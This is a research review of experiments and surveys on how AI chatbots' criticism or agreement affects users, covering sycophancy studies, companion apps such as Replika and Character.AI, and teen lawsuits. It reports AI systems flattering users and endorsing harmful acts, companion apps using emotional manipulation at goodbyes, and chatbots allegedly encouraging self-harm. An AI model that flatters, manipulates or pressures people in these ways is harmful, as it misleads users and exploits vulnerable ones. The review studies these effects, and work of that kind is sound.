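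People criticized by an AI still showed mnemic neglect, a tendency to remember threatening information about themselves less well than other information. Anger and lower state self-esteem statistically accounted for this bias. People seem to learn less from an AI's criticism when it hurts or angers them, but still more than they learn from a human's. If users with low self-esteem are hurt more easily, they might also learn less, but Turel's results do not establish this.

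Users outside a laboratory can avoid criticism. *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity* found that people were far more likely to ask an AI for feedback after a success than after a failure, although feedback on failures improved their later performance and feedback on successes made it worse. More skilled people were more likely to ask after a failure and gained more from the feedback, so access to the AI widened the gap between them and less skilled people. The less skilled users lost out by getting too little criticism, perhaps because they were protecting their feelings or did not realise which feedback would help.

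AI feedback can also unsettle people without being negative. Zhang and Teuta studied 350 working MBA students and found that AI feedback was associated with higher self-efficacy and motivation, but also with feeling devalued. In their comments, participants said the feedback confirmed their competence but also showed that a machine could replace them. The study covered AI feedback in general and relied on a statistical model of how people's attitudes were related, so it does not isolate the effect of criticism, but it points to a source of discouragement that softer wording would not remove.

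### Who would a machine's criticism hurt most?

None of the five papers that compared criticism from people and machines (Thuillard, Marx, Li, Liao and Turel) reports testing whether a person's usual self-esteem, age or mental health changed the effect. State self-esteem, which is how people feel about themselves at the moment, appears only as an outcome or as a step between the criticism and an outcome. The characteristics that were tested, such as knowledge of AI and dislike of algorithms, concern how people view the critic.

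The two ideas about machine criticism make opposite predictions for people with low self-esteem. Josephs and colleagues discuss a theory that low self-esteem comes from a fear of rejection, which makes people very alert to what others think of them. If criticism hurts because of that alertness, people with low self-esteem have the most to gain from a critic that cannot reject them. They might show a chatbot a weak draft that they would never show a friend.

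But if criticism hurts because people believe it, the same users could be worse off with a machine. People with high self-esteem protect themselves by questioning the test or the tester. People with low self-esteem do this less, and they have even less reason to when the critic seems objective. Li and colleagues found that users who fear rejection felt less ashamed after a chatbot's criticism but became less confident that they could do the task, which suggests that whether a machine is worse for them may depend on the outcome measured.

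Testing this would take a much larger experiment than any of these. Li and colleagues typically found differences of around 0.4 standard deviations between criticism from an AI and from a person, and researchers need about 200 people to detect a difference of that size. By Gelman's rule of thumb, they could need around 3,200 to find out whether the difference is 50% larger or smaller in people with low self-esteem.

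## Experiments comparing chatbots that agree with chatbots that challenge

Whether a chatbot's criticism harms someone depends partly on what they would have heard instead. A chatbot that doesn't dispute the café owner's forecast may tell her that it looks sound and help her write it up for the bank. Several recent experiments have compared chatbots that agree with users and chatbots that challenge them, and the results give some idea of what people lose when a chatbot doesn't push back.

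### How often chatbots agree

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 AI models approved of what users had done or planned to do. On everyday requests for advice, the models approved in about 87 percent of the replies that took a clear side, compared with 39 percent for human advisers. The study also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51 percent of cases. On statements about harmful acts, such as pasting a former boss's signature onto a document, the models approved in 47 percent of the replies that took a side.

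However, most replies to the advice requests and harmful statements did not take a clear side. In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) give the counts for each model. GPT-5 approved of harmful acts in 57 percent of its clear replies, but only 8 percent of its replies were clear, so it explicitly approved of about 4 percent of the statements. The unclear replies aren't necessarily neutral, since a chatbot that helps with a plan without comment may seem to endorse it. The researchers found the same overall pattern when they counted the unclear replies in other ways.

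All of those models date from 2025 or earlier. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested 102 models, including those behind the leading chat products in September 2026. Each model received 60 messages in which a user described a decision and said which way they were leaning. Every model gave more arguments for the user's side than against it, with no significant trend since 2024, but the models did give some opposing arguments. In Conlon and Schwardmann's March 2026 experiment with real people, an ordinary chatbot gave 62 percent of its arguments for the user's side and the rest against it.

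### Agreement about personal conflicts

Cheng and colleagues then tested how agreement affects people in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined being someone whom the Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers chose fairly mild conflicts, such as not inviting a sibling to a party.

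In the third experiment, people whose chatbot agreed with them rated their belief that they were in the right at about 5.1 out of 7, compared with about 4.1 for people whose chatbot challenged them. Those whose chatbot agreed were also about 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The differences were larger in the imagined conflicts, at 43 to 62 percent for feeling in the right and 21 to 28 percent for willingness to repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50 percent of those whose chatbot had agreed with them apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 percent of those whose chatbot had challenged them.

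Neither making the reply warm and chatty nor telling people that a human had written it changed these effects. The agreeing chatbot's effect may have come partly from how rarely it invited people to consider the other person's point of view. It did so in fewer than 10 percent of its messages, much less often than the challenging chatbot did.

These experiments can't show how much of the difference came from agreement and how much from criticism, because they had no neutral group. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval. The challenging chatbot in the third experiment was polite in tone but harsh in substance. Its instructions were to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. Some participants must have behaved well in their conflict, and persuading them to apologise did not obviously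 help them. The imagined conflicts are better evidence that agreement misleads people, since a crowd had at least judged those cases beforehand.

Lee (2026) describes a 2026 experiment by Hall and Hart in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It is people who choose the AI that agrees"). In the experiment, 438 people discussed one of their own relationship problems with a chatbot that validated their view, one that challenged it, or a popular chatbot on its default settings. People liked the validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth. The default chatbot had much the same effect as the validating one on attraction, enjoyment and engagement.

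If that is typical, people who take relationship problems to an ordinary chatbot already miss most of the benefit of being challenged. It is less clear how large that benefit is, because people can feel they have learned something without making a better decision, and they may write more only because they have to defend themselves.

### Controlling for a trait and testing it as a moderator

Cheng and colleagues report that their effects held after they controlled for traits such as age, personality and familiarity with AI. This could be mistaken for evidence that agreement affects everyone equally. In its simplest form, an analysis that controls for a trait fits an equation like this one, where *agreement* is 1 if the chatbot agreed and 0 if it challenged:

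rating = *a* + *b* × agreement + *c* × trait

The effect of agreement is *b*, a single number for everybody. Suppose agreement made people with low self-esteem feel 2 points more in the right and did nothing to anyone else. If half the participants had low self-esteem, *b* would come out at about 1, whether or not self-esteem was in the equation. The effect would "hold after controlling for self-esteem" even though half the people did not respond at all. To find that out, researchers have to add another term:

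rating = *a* + *b* × agreement + *c* × trait + *d* × agreement × trait

The value of *d* shows how much the effect changes with the trait, and it is easy to confuse with *c*. In the first imagined-conflict experiment, for example, more neurotic people rated themselves as less in the right overall (*c*), but neuroticism did not significantly change how agreement affected them (*d*).

Cheng and colleagues did run this second kind of test, on age, gender, ethnicity, personality, attitudes to AI and use of AI. In the first experiment, one result on people's judgements survived correction for the number of tests. Agreement did more to convince people they were right if they had positive attitudes to AI. The researchers did not find this again when people discussed their own conflicts.

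That failure to replicate may be less clear-cut than it looks. In both experiments, the effect of agreement on willingness to repair the relationship increased with positive attitudes to AI by almost the same amount (0.21 and 0.20 points for each point on the attitude scale). Neither result passed the correction on its own, but pooling them makes chance an unlikely explanation (p ≈ 0.0002). We chose these two results after seeing them, so they are a lead to follow up rather than a finding. Participants also reported their attitudes after interacting with the AI, and being told they were right may have improved their opinion of AI.

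The same problem affects the second experiment's finding that agreement had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser objective. They could judge the adviser only after reading its reply, so some may have called it objective because it had already convinced them.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible to sycophantic AI. Their results support that, but that doesn't mean everyone is equally susceptible. Suppose a trait divided the 800 people in the third experiment into two equal groups, and the effect differed between them by half the average effect, as in Gelman's rule of thumb. We estimate from the published confidence intervals that the experiment had about a 60 percent chance of detecting such a difference in how right people felt, but only about 15 percent for willingness to repair. Correcting for many tests would lower both chances. The participants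 were adults, and the researchers did not measure self-esteem or mental health.

### Political opinions and self-image

Agreement can also change how people see themselves. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes three experiments by Steve Rathje and colleagues with 3,285 people in total. In the first, three groups discussed gun control with a chatbot that affirmed their views, one that questioned their views, or one with no special instructions. A fourth group chatted about cats and dogs. The second experiment covered abortion, immigration and healthcare.

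Talking with an affirming chatbot made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, while talking with a questioning one made them less so. The affirming chatbots also led people to rate themselves further above average on desirable traits. People tended to see the affirming chatbots as unbiased and the questioning ones as highly biased, so users who trust whichever chatbot seems less biased will tend to choose one that flatters them.

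The third experiment separated the effects of facts from those of validation. Some chatbots gave participants facts that supported or opposed their position, and others just agreed or disagreed. One-sided facts did most to make opinions more extreme and certain, while validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation. A chatbot that never compliments users could therefore still mislead them by its choice of facts. A list of cafés that succeeded with similar forecasts might harm the café owner more than being told her idea is brilliant.

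Whether thinking more highly of oneself is harmful depends on where a person starts. Someone who already overrates their judgement may become more reckless after a flattering chat, but someone with low self-esteem who underrates their abilities might end up with a more accurate view. An average rise in self-ratings doesn't show which outcome is more common. It does suggest that a teenager or adult with low self-esteem would not necessarily be harmed most by an agreeable chatbot, at least in terms of self-image.

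### Novices who start with wrong ideas

*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) used a task with a measurable result, unlike political and personal disputes, where researchers often can't say who is right. In the experiment, 24 undergraduates with basic knowledge of machine learning tried to repair two programs that made poor predictions. The researchers had planted four mistakes in each program, such as badly unbalanced data. The students wrote down what they thought was wrong, then had 10 to 15 minutes to fix the program with a chatbot's help. Each student used a chatbot that agreed with them for one program and a chatbot that corrected them for the other.

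Students achieved an average of 49 percent of the possible improvement with the correcting chatbot. With the agreeing one, they achieved 5 percent, which was not distinguishable from no improvement. They relied on unhelpful advice in nearly half of their interactions with the agreeing chatbot, compared with 3 percent for the correcting one. Students also rated how sure they were that various statements about the program were true, on a scale from −100 to 100. After accounting for students' initial beliefs, the agreeing chatbot left them about 22 points less confident in the right direction.

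This is a large effect, although it varied a great deal between students. The correcting chatbot was also unusually well informed, because it didn't have to find the students' mistakes itself. A separate AI model compared each student's message with the answer key and gave both chatbots a list of the student's misconceptions, but the other chatbot was instructed to go along with the student anyway.

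Most students (71 percent) noticed no difference between the two chatbots, and they rated both as about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. They did not seem to mind the corrections, which the chatbot gave in a friendly way, with replies along the lines of "Great idea, but let's correct some misconceptions". Since most students noticed no difference, people may not be able to protect themselves from flattery by spotting it.

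The agreeing chatbot harmed students mostly when they told it what they believed. In early trials, students who only asked what was wrong with the code got similar answers from both chatbots, so the researchers encouraged participants to offer their own theories. Outside the laboratory, a user who asks "How many customers should I expect?" may get a more honest answer than one who writes "I'm expecting 100 customers a day."

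The study included no experts, so it can't show that novices lose more from agreement than experts do. It found that the effect on students' beliefs depended on how much they normally used AI, and the agreeing chatbot appeared to do less damage to the beliefs of frequent users. But 15 of the 24 students used AI every day and only three used it infrequently, so this comparison rests on very few people.

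### Flattering advice that still changed minds

Experiments so far suggest that agreement hardens people's views, but Conlon and Schwardmann found the opposite for ordinary chatbots. They gave 1,510 American adults ten decisions each from a set of 30, including how much to invest, how much money to give a stranger and how to estimate a tax bill. Participants said which way they were leaning. For each decision, the researchers then randomly assigned them to decide alone, talk to an ordinary chatbot for a few minutes, or talk to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

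The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap between people leaning in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the 1.03 standard deviation gap measured without a chatbot. Both sides moved towards the middle by about the same amount. The gap would have widened if agreement had pushed people further in the direction they already favoured, and 82 percent of 249 researchers surveyed had expected it to widen.

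On the questions with correct answers, people were also more accurate after talking to the ordinary chatbot, by 0.12 standard deviations. This matters because moving closer together is not always an improvement, since one side may have been right to begin with. The chatbot told to be more supportive gave 77 percent of its arguments for the user's side, and with it the two sides barely moved closer together (0.03 standard deviations, not significant). The extra agreement mainly deprived people of the benefit of the advice they would otherwise have received, but it did not leave the two sides further apart than if they had decided alone.

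Part of the conflict with the earlier experiments comes from what each one compared:

| | Strongly agreeing chatbot | Ordinary chatbot | Challenging chatbot | No advice on the topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Rathje and colleagues (first experiment) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hall and Hart | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Bo and colleagues | Yes | – | Yes | – |
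| Conlon and Schwardmann | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |

Only two of these experiments included both an ordinary chatbot and a group that got no advice on the topic, the comparison needed to tell whether today's chatbots leave people worse off than no chatbot. Neither supports the worst fears about ordinary chatbots. Conlon and Schwardmann report that Rathje and colleagues found no effect of ordinary chatbots on political attitudes.

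The topics also differ. Few people's pride depends on how they split a budget between two goods, but most would rather not hear that they treated a friend badly. Conlon and Schwardmann did not find that the chatbot's effect differed between moral and other decisions, but their moral tasks did not ask people to judge their own past behaviour. They accept that agreement may do more harm on subjects closer to people's identity.

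### Allowing for flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people learn from flattering advice because they expect the flattery and subtract it. In a simplified version of this idea, a chatbot's advice is the evidence plus some flattery, and the user removes as much flattery as they expect:

user's conclusion = evidence + (actual flattery − expected flattery)

Suppose the evidence points to 60 customers a day, but the café owner hopes for 100 and the chatbot tells her 75 to please her. If she expects it to exaggerate by 15, she subtracts 15 and gets 60. If she expects it to exaggerate by only 5, she gets 70, and if she fully believes it, she settles on 75. Even 75 is closer to the truth than the 100 she started with, which could explain how flattering advice can still help. People who underestimate how much the chatbot flatters them lose the most.

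The evidence on individual users fits this explanation. People who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning than people who used it less (p = 0.02), perhaps because they had learned to discount its praise. But weekly users also found the conversations more useful, by 0.43 standard deviations. They may have paid more attention to the chatbot or trusted it more, and so absorbed more of whatever it told them.

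That second reading would also explain the hint from Cheng and colleagues that people who like AI are more affected by its agreement. An enthusiastic user would gain more from a chatbot that includes some opposing arguments and lose more from one that leaves them out. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by asking people, before they talk to a chatbot, how much flattery they expect.

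### How much agreement people trust

Findings about which chatbots people prefer also seem to conflict. Cheng and colleagues found that participants rated agreeing replies as 9 to 15 percent better in quality and were 13 percent more likely to say they would use the agreeing chatbot again. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment rated the more supportive chatbot as slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

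*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (Yu and Rau, 2026) helps to reconcile these results by testing five levels of agreement instead of two. About 1,000 people read about conflicts at work or in private life, each followed by an AI's reply. The replies ranged from critical, through neutral, mildly supportive and sycophantic, to glorifying the user's point of view. Trust in the AI and its perceived competence were highest at intermediate levels and lower towards both ends.

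On such a curve, people would prefer agreement to condemnation, the choice Cheng and colleagues gave them. Ordinary chatbots may already be near the top of the curve. If so, people would like them less if they became more flattering, and companies would have little reason to make them either much more flattering or more critical.

The five levels of support also differed in tone. The critical replies were challenging and the neutral ones impersonal, while the mildly supportive ones were polite and a little warm. People may have distrusted the critical replies because they were cold, rather than because they disagreed. The students rated a friendly chatbot that corrected them as highly as one that agreed with them, which suggests that tone explains at least some of the distrust. Testing this properly would require replies that are both critical and warm.

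### Who loses most when pushback is missing

For questions with two possible answers, we can extend the earlier worked example to estimate what different users lose. A chatbot that always agrees leaves users as accurate as they were. A candid chatbot disagrees whenever its own answer is different. Let *p* be the chance that the user is right and *q* the chance that the AI is right, and assume that their errors are independent. Candour then changes the user's accuracy by

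(1 − *p*) × *q* × P(yields to a right AI) − *p* × (1 − *q*) × P(yields to a wrong AI)

The first part is the mistakes that the chatbot corrects, and the second is the right answers that it talks people out of. If people yield at the rates that Berger and colleagues found (34 percent to a right AI and 20 percent to a wrong one), this is how much accuracy they would gain or lose if a chatbot stopped agreeing with everything and became candid:

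| | AI right 80% of the time | AI right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Novice, right 60% of the time | +8.5 points | +12.3 points |
| Expert, right 90% of the time | −0.9 points | +2.3 points |

The novice loses much more than the expert from an agreeable chatbot because the novice has more mistakes to correct. With the less accurate AI, the expert does slightly better if the chatbot agrees. The calculation assumes that novices and experts change their answers at the same rates when the chatbot disagrees. A novice who rejects every correction would lose nothing with an agreeable chatbot, so the largest losses should fall on people who are often wrong but willing to listen. The experiment by Bo and colleagues fits this, but it included no experts, so it can't confirm that novices lose more.

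There is no similar calculation for self-esteem, age or mental health. None of the evidence here shows whether people with low self-esteem lose more or less than others when a chatbot stops disagreeing with them. They might lose more if they are more willing to accept corrections. But someone who already blames themselves for every quarrel could be better off with a chatbot that takes their side than with one that tells them they were wrong regardless of the facts. For people with delusions, agreement may be much more dangerous than it was for the participants in these experiments, who mostly had a single short conversation about an everyday problem.

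Some of the harm also falls on people who never used the chatbot. When agreement made participants less willing to apologise, the person most immediately harmed may have been, for example, a sibling who didn't get an invitation. Researchers who measured only users' feelings would count that conversation as a success, because the user enjoyed it and wanted to come back.

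## Trials and records of companion chatbot use

Most of the experiments described so far lasted for one conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot, but some people talk to a companion chatbot every day for months. Studies of companion chatbots could show how disagreement affects people who have grown attached to one, but hardly any have examined disagreement. Researchers have mainly measured loneliness, attachment and emotional dependence (distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it).

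Some of their results still bear on unequal harm. One trial tested whether the same companion affects lonely or struggling people more than others, and other studies recorded how users react when a companion pressures them to stay or suddenly changes. But pressure is different from a reasoned objection, and companion users may not hear many objections. Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *She's Like a Person but Better*, surveyed 204 heavy users of ChatGPT and the companion chatbot Replika and interviewed 30. Both chatbots appealed to users partly because they were always available and seemed endlessly tolerant.

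### Three weeks with Replika

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults aged 18 to 72 to either text with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least 10 minutes a day over 21 days. Of the 155 who finished, 78 had used Replika.

The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in satisfaction with their social lives, or in how much they thought the daily task had affected their relationships. Replika users reported wanting company and support more than the other group after one and two weeks (about 1.9 versus 1.5 on a five-point scale), but this difference had disappeared by the end. We estimate that the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed a small effect on loneliness.

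The researchers also tested whether Replika affected vulnerable people more. They sorted its users into two groups by current mental health conditions, loneliness, self-esteem, neuroticism and satisfaction with their social lives. The 31 people in the more vulnerable group did not report a greater impact on their social lives than the other 47 (p = 0.40).

This is one of the few direct tests of unequal effects, and one of the few to include self-esteem, but it did not distinguish harm from help. Participants rated the impact from 1 (very harmful) to 7 (very helpful), and the researchers compared how far the ratings were from the neutral midpoint of 4. Answers of 2 and 6 therefore got the same score. If Replika had harmed the vulnerable group and helped the others by the same amount, the test would have found no difference. It could also reliably detect a difference in the size of the impact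 only if that difference was about 0.65 standard deviations or more.

How people saw the chatbot mattered more than how vulnerable they were. People who attributed more human qualities to Replika, such as feelings and consciousness, reported a larger impact on their relationships, and usually a more positive one. In one exploratory analysis, people with lower self-esteem were more likely to see it as humanlike. But that link may be due to chance, because the analysis fitted 20 predictors to 78 people and a more cautious version did not keep self-esteem as a predictor.

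Four weeks after the trial, only 22 percent of participants who answered a follow-up survey said they had kept using Replika, compared with 62 percent for the word games. But the participants had not sought out a companion, and people who do may become attached more easily.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a larger trial, found several characteristics linked to worse outcomes. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

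On average, participants became very slightly less lonely and spent very slightly less time with other people. Every participant used a chatbot, so the season or anything else that changed during those weeks could explain both results. People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, and people who were having a bad month may have talked to it more.

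These are the characteristics that predicted how people felt at the end, after the researchers allowed for how they had felt at the start:

| Characteristic at the start | Outcome after four weeks | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger tendency to become attached to others | More loneliness | 0.11 |
| Tendency to avoid one's own emotions | More loneliness | 0.07 |
| Previous use of companion chatbots | More emotional dependence | 0.12 |
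| Older age | More emotional dependence | 0.02 |

In the terms of the clinical research described earlier, the characteristics in this table are predictors. The analysis does not show that they are moderators, so it does not establish that chatbots harm people with these characteristics more than others. People who become strongly attached to others might have grown lonelier that month without ChatGPT, and only a group that didn't use a chatbot could have shown whether they would have. Fang and colleagues describe these analyses as exploratory and say that controlled experiments would be needed to establish causes.

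The trial has some better tests of whether randomly assigned features of the chatbot affected some people differently. Among people who were already emotionally dependent on chatbots at the first measurement, those who used the expressive voice ended up less dependent than those who used text. Personal conversations seemed to reduce socialising further among people who already socialised little. Both effects are small and come from a long series of comparisons. They also concern the chatbot's voice and the conversation topic, and nobody has run the same kind of trial varying how often a companion disagrees.

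Companions did better in some other trials. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reviews experiments in which talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a stranger, although the benefit did not grow over a week of daily use. In another trial, texting a randomly chosen person every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot. A chatbot could therefore be better for a lonely person than spending the evening alone, but still worse than human company.

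### Why unhappy people may choose companions

Surveys of existing companion users avoid the problem of reluctant recruits but have a different one. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters. Those who used it mainly for companionship reported lower wellbeing than other users (a coefficient of −0.48).

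People who feel worse may be more likely to look for a companion, and this alone can produce lower average wellbeing among users. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people are lonely and rate their wellbeing at 4 out of 7, while the other 800 rate theirs at 6. Half of the lonely people and one in eight of the others use a companion that has no effect on anyone. That makes 100 users from each group, with an average wellbeing of 5. The 800 people who don't use a companion include only 100 lonely ones, so their average is 5.75, three quarters of a point higher than the users' average.

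The survey supports this explanation in part, since people with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use Character.AI for companionship. The link with lower wellbeing was also stronger among people who used it intensively or told it more about themselves, at least when the researchers went by people's stated reasons for using it. Heavy use might do harm, but the unhappiest people might also use companions most. In chat histories shared by 237 participants, suicidal thoughts came up in 18 percent of the conversations in which people disclosed the most.

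The link between companionship use and lower wellbeing was about the same for people with few close ties as for people with many (p = 0.51 for the interaction), and a further test suggested that any difference was small. Companion chatbots therefore did not seem to make up for a lack of friends.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same group, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and asked 439 of them the same questions about a year later, which can help to establish what came first. Heavier users at the start tended to be heavier users a year later, and heavier users at that point reported lower wellbeing and less time with others. But earlier use had no direct link to later wellbeing once the researchers allowed for initial wellbeing and later use. The link between heavier use and lower wellbeing therefore comes from answers given in the same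 survey, which don't show which caused the other. The researchers say future studies should examine characteristics such as loneliness, attachment style and previous mental health.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, used Reddit posts to look for stronger evidence of cause and effect. They compared 1,984 people who wrote about their Replika with people whose earlier posts were similar but who discussed ordinary chatbots, voice assistants or no AI at all. They used software to look for signs of distress in what each person wrote in the year before and the year after first posting about Replika.

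After that first post, language suggesting loneliness was 63 to 106 percent more common among Replika users than in the matched groups, and language suggesting suicidal thoughts was 28 to 52 percent more common. A second analysis, which compared how the groups changed over time, also found increases, but they appear to amount to about one post in a hundred or less. In the before-and-after figures, lonely language seems to have hardly changed among Replika users and to have become rarer in the other groups. Replika users may therefore have missed an improvement that the other groups had, rather than becoming much lonelier.

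Matching people on their old posts can't show why someone downloaded a companion in a particular week. One of the 18 users the researchers interviewed had lost his girlfriend and talked to a chatbot character that reminded him of her. Because his grief came before the chatbot, a rise in sad posts after he started using it would be weak evidence of the chatbot's effect. Replika's maker also removed the app's erotic role-play feature in early 2023, near the start of the period in which the researchers looked for Replika users, so some of the distress may have been about that change.

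### Pressure when users try to leave

Some companion apps pressure users who say goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* tested six popular apps by having GPT-4o play a user who chatted and then said it was leaving, 200 times for each app. Five of the apps responded with emotional manipulation in 37 percent of cases on average, ranging from 13.5 percent for Chai to 59 percent for PolyBuzz. The sixth, Flourish, which is designed for wellbeing, never did. The manipulative replies came after only four exchanges, so users would not need a long relationship with a companion to receive them.

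The researchers then had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. The companion gave one of six randomly assigned replies, and participants could leave or keep talking. In a separate experiment, another 1,137 people only read a goodbye and its reply, then rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app. These are the averages:

| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time spent | Extra messages sent | Intention to stop using the app |
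|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hinting that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complaining that the user is leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Pleading that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five kinds of pressure kept people talking for longer. The hint worked by making people curious, while the more forceful replies made them angry enough to answer back. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the effect of any reply, though people may feel little guilt towards a chatbot they met 15 minutes ago. Among people who sent at least one more message, about three quarters repeated that they were leaving, and many did so politely.

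The hint kept people longest and put them off least, so users may not object to the kind of pressure that affects them most, which makes complaints a poor guide to harm. The extra time averaged less than a minute and a half, but the same tactic every evening could take up much more of someone's time.

The experiments provide almost no evidence about who is most affected. The researchers tested only one difference between conversations, their length, and the hint worked equally well after 5 and 15 minutes. They did not report whether age, loneliness, attachment or self-esteem changed the effect. De Freitas, who also worked on these experiments, predicts that pleading will hold people longer if they are more attached to the companion, because they will feel responsible for it. He also suggests that adolescents, and older people who have lost family or pets, may be especially vulnerable. These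 predictions are reasonable, but nobody seems to have tested them yet.

Pressure at goodbyes is only one kind of harmful behaviour by companions. *CoMPASS* (2026) describes an earlier study that sorted 35,390 excerpts from Replika conversations into six types of harm, including harassment, verbal abuse and encouragement of self-harm. The study shows that these harms occur, but not which users they hurt most. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) warns that a companion could send anxious messages while its user is offline or react badly when the user mentions other relationships. This would make it harder for an isolated person to find other company, but the paper does not measure the risk.

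*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) examines real conversations with companion chatbots and finds that emotional dependence was one of the problems that most often appeared alongside harm to relationships. One participant felt sad about confiding in an AI because "it feels like I have no one else". A person in that position has more to lose if the chatbot's replies turn cold or hostile, but the sadness may have come before the dependence.

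### When a companion changes or refuses

Companies sometimes change a companion so much that it no longer behaves as its users expect. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) notes that updates can alter a companion's personality, features can disappear without warning, and services can close. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a study of emotional dependence on Replika, in which users reported intense feelings of loss after such changes.

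The removal of erotic role-play from Replika is the closest real example of a companion that began to refuse its users. De Freitas describes a study that compared Reddit posts from before and after that change, and from before and after OpenAI replaced GPT-4 with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Both changes caused a backlash, but Replika users showed more sadness and more signs of poor mental health. In both cases, the reaction was worse among people who described the chatbot as someone they were attached to.

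This is the clearest sign that attachment makes a change in a companion chatbot more painful. It isn't a clean test, though, because the evidence of people's attachment came from their posts about the change. Someone who is grieving may describe a chatbot as a lost partner partly because of the grief. A better study would measure attachment before the change and then follow the same people through it.

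Users also lost something they valued, which is different from being told they are wrong. Even so, the results suggest that who is disagreeing may matter as much as what they say. In another study that De Freitas describes, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone in their lives except a close family member, while ChatGPT users felt less close to it than to any of the people they were asked about. The earlier research on group pressure found that people's self-esteem fell when a group they wanted to belong to disagreed with them. If a companion matters to attached users in a similar way, its criticism might hurt them more than the same words from an ordinary assistant. It might also persuade them more, which could help or harm them.

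### Teenagers

Many teenagers use AI companions, but the trials described here did not study this age group. The best data on how many do come from a survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 by Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children's use of technology. According to De Freitas's summary, 72 percent had tried an AI companion by spring 2025, 52 percent used one at least a few times a month and 13 percent used one every day. A third had chosen a companion over a real person for a serious conversation, and 12 percent used one for emotional support.

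Based on these figures, many teenagers could be exposed to pressure or bad advice. The survey cannot show whether this affects them more than adults, because it included no adults and did not test how teenagers react when a companion disagrees with them. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, older participants ended up slightly more dependent, but that is weak evidence about people under 18. Some teenagers may also benefit, since 18 percent of those surveyed used companions to practise social skills.

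The most detailed accounts of harm to teenagers come from lawsuits. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had become attached to one of its characters. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* recounts that he killed himself shortly after the companion asked him to "come home" to her. His mother alleged that the product's design made him dependent and contributed to his death. The messages are better established than their effect, because a lawsuit about one death can't show what would have happened without the chatbot.

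Two Texas families sued in December 2024. One alleged that when a 17-year-old complained about his parents' limits on screen time, a Character.AI chatbot expressed sympathy for children who kill their parents. If the account is accurate, the chatbot failed to push back when it should have. The Florida case is mainly about attachment and emotional pressure. Neither family mainly complained that a chatbot had upset a teenager by disagreeing with him.

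In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of Garcia's claims to go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether the claims would then be valid. Character.AI and Google, which the families had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle these and other cases, so no court has ruled on whether the chatbots caused the harm.

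## Chat logs and clinical evidence on users with mental illness

Lawsuits usually quote a few messages picked by one side, but researchers have since read the full chat histories of some people who came to harm. Most of these people had delusions, which are false beliefs held firmly despite evidence against them. Delusions are a symptom of psychosis, a state in which people lose touch with reality and may also hear voices or have disordered thoughts. The press often calls these cases "AI psychosis", although that is not a diagnosis.

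In most of the recorded cases, the chatbot agreed too much. These cases don't show that blunt disagreement would have helped, and criticism may discourage people with depression or anxiety, which is a different risk from too much agreement.

### The logs of 19 users

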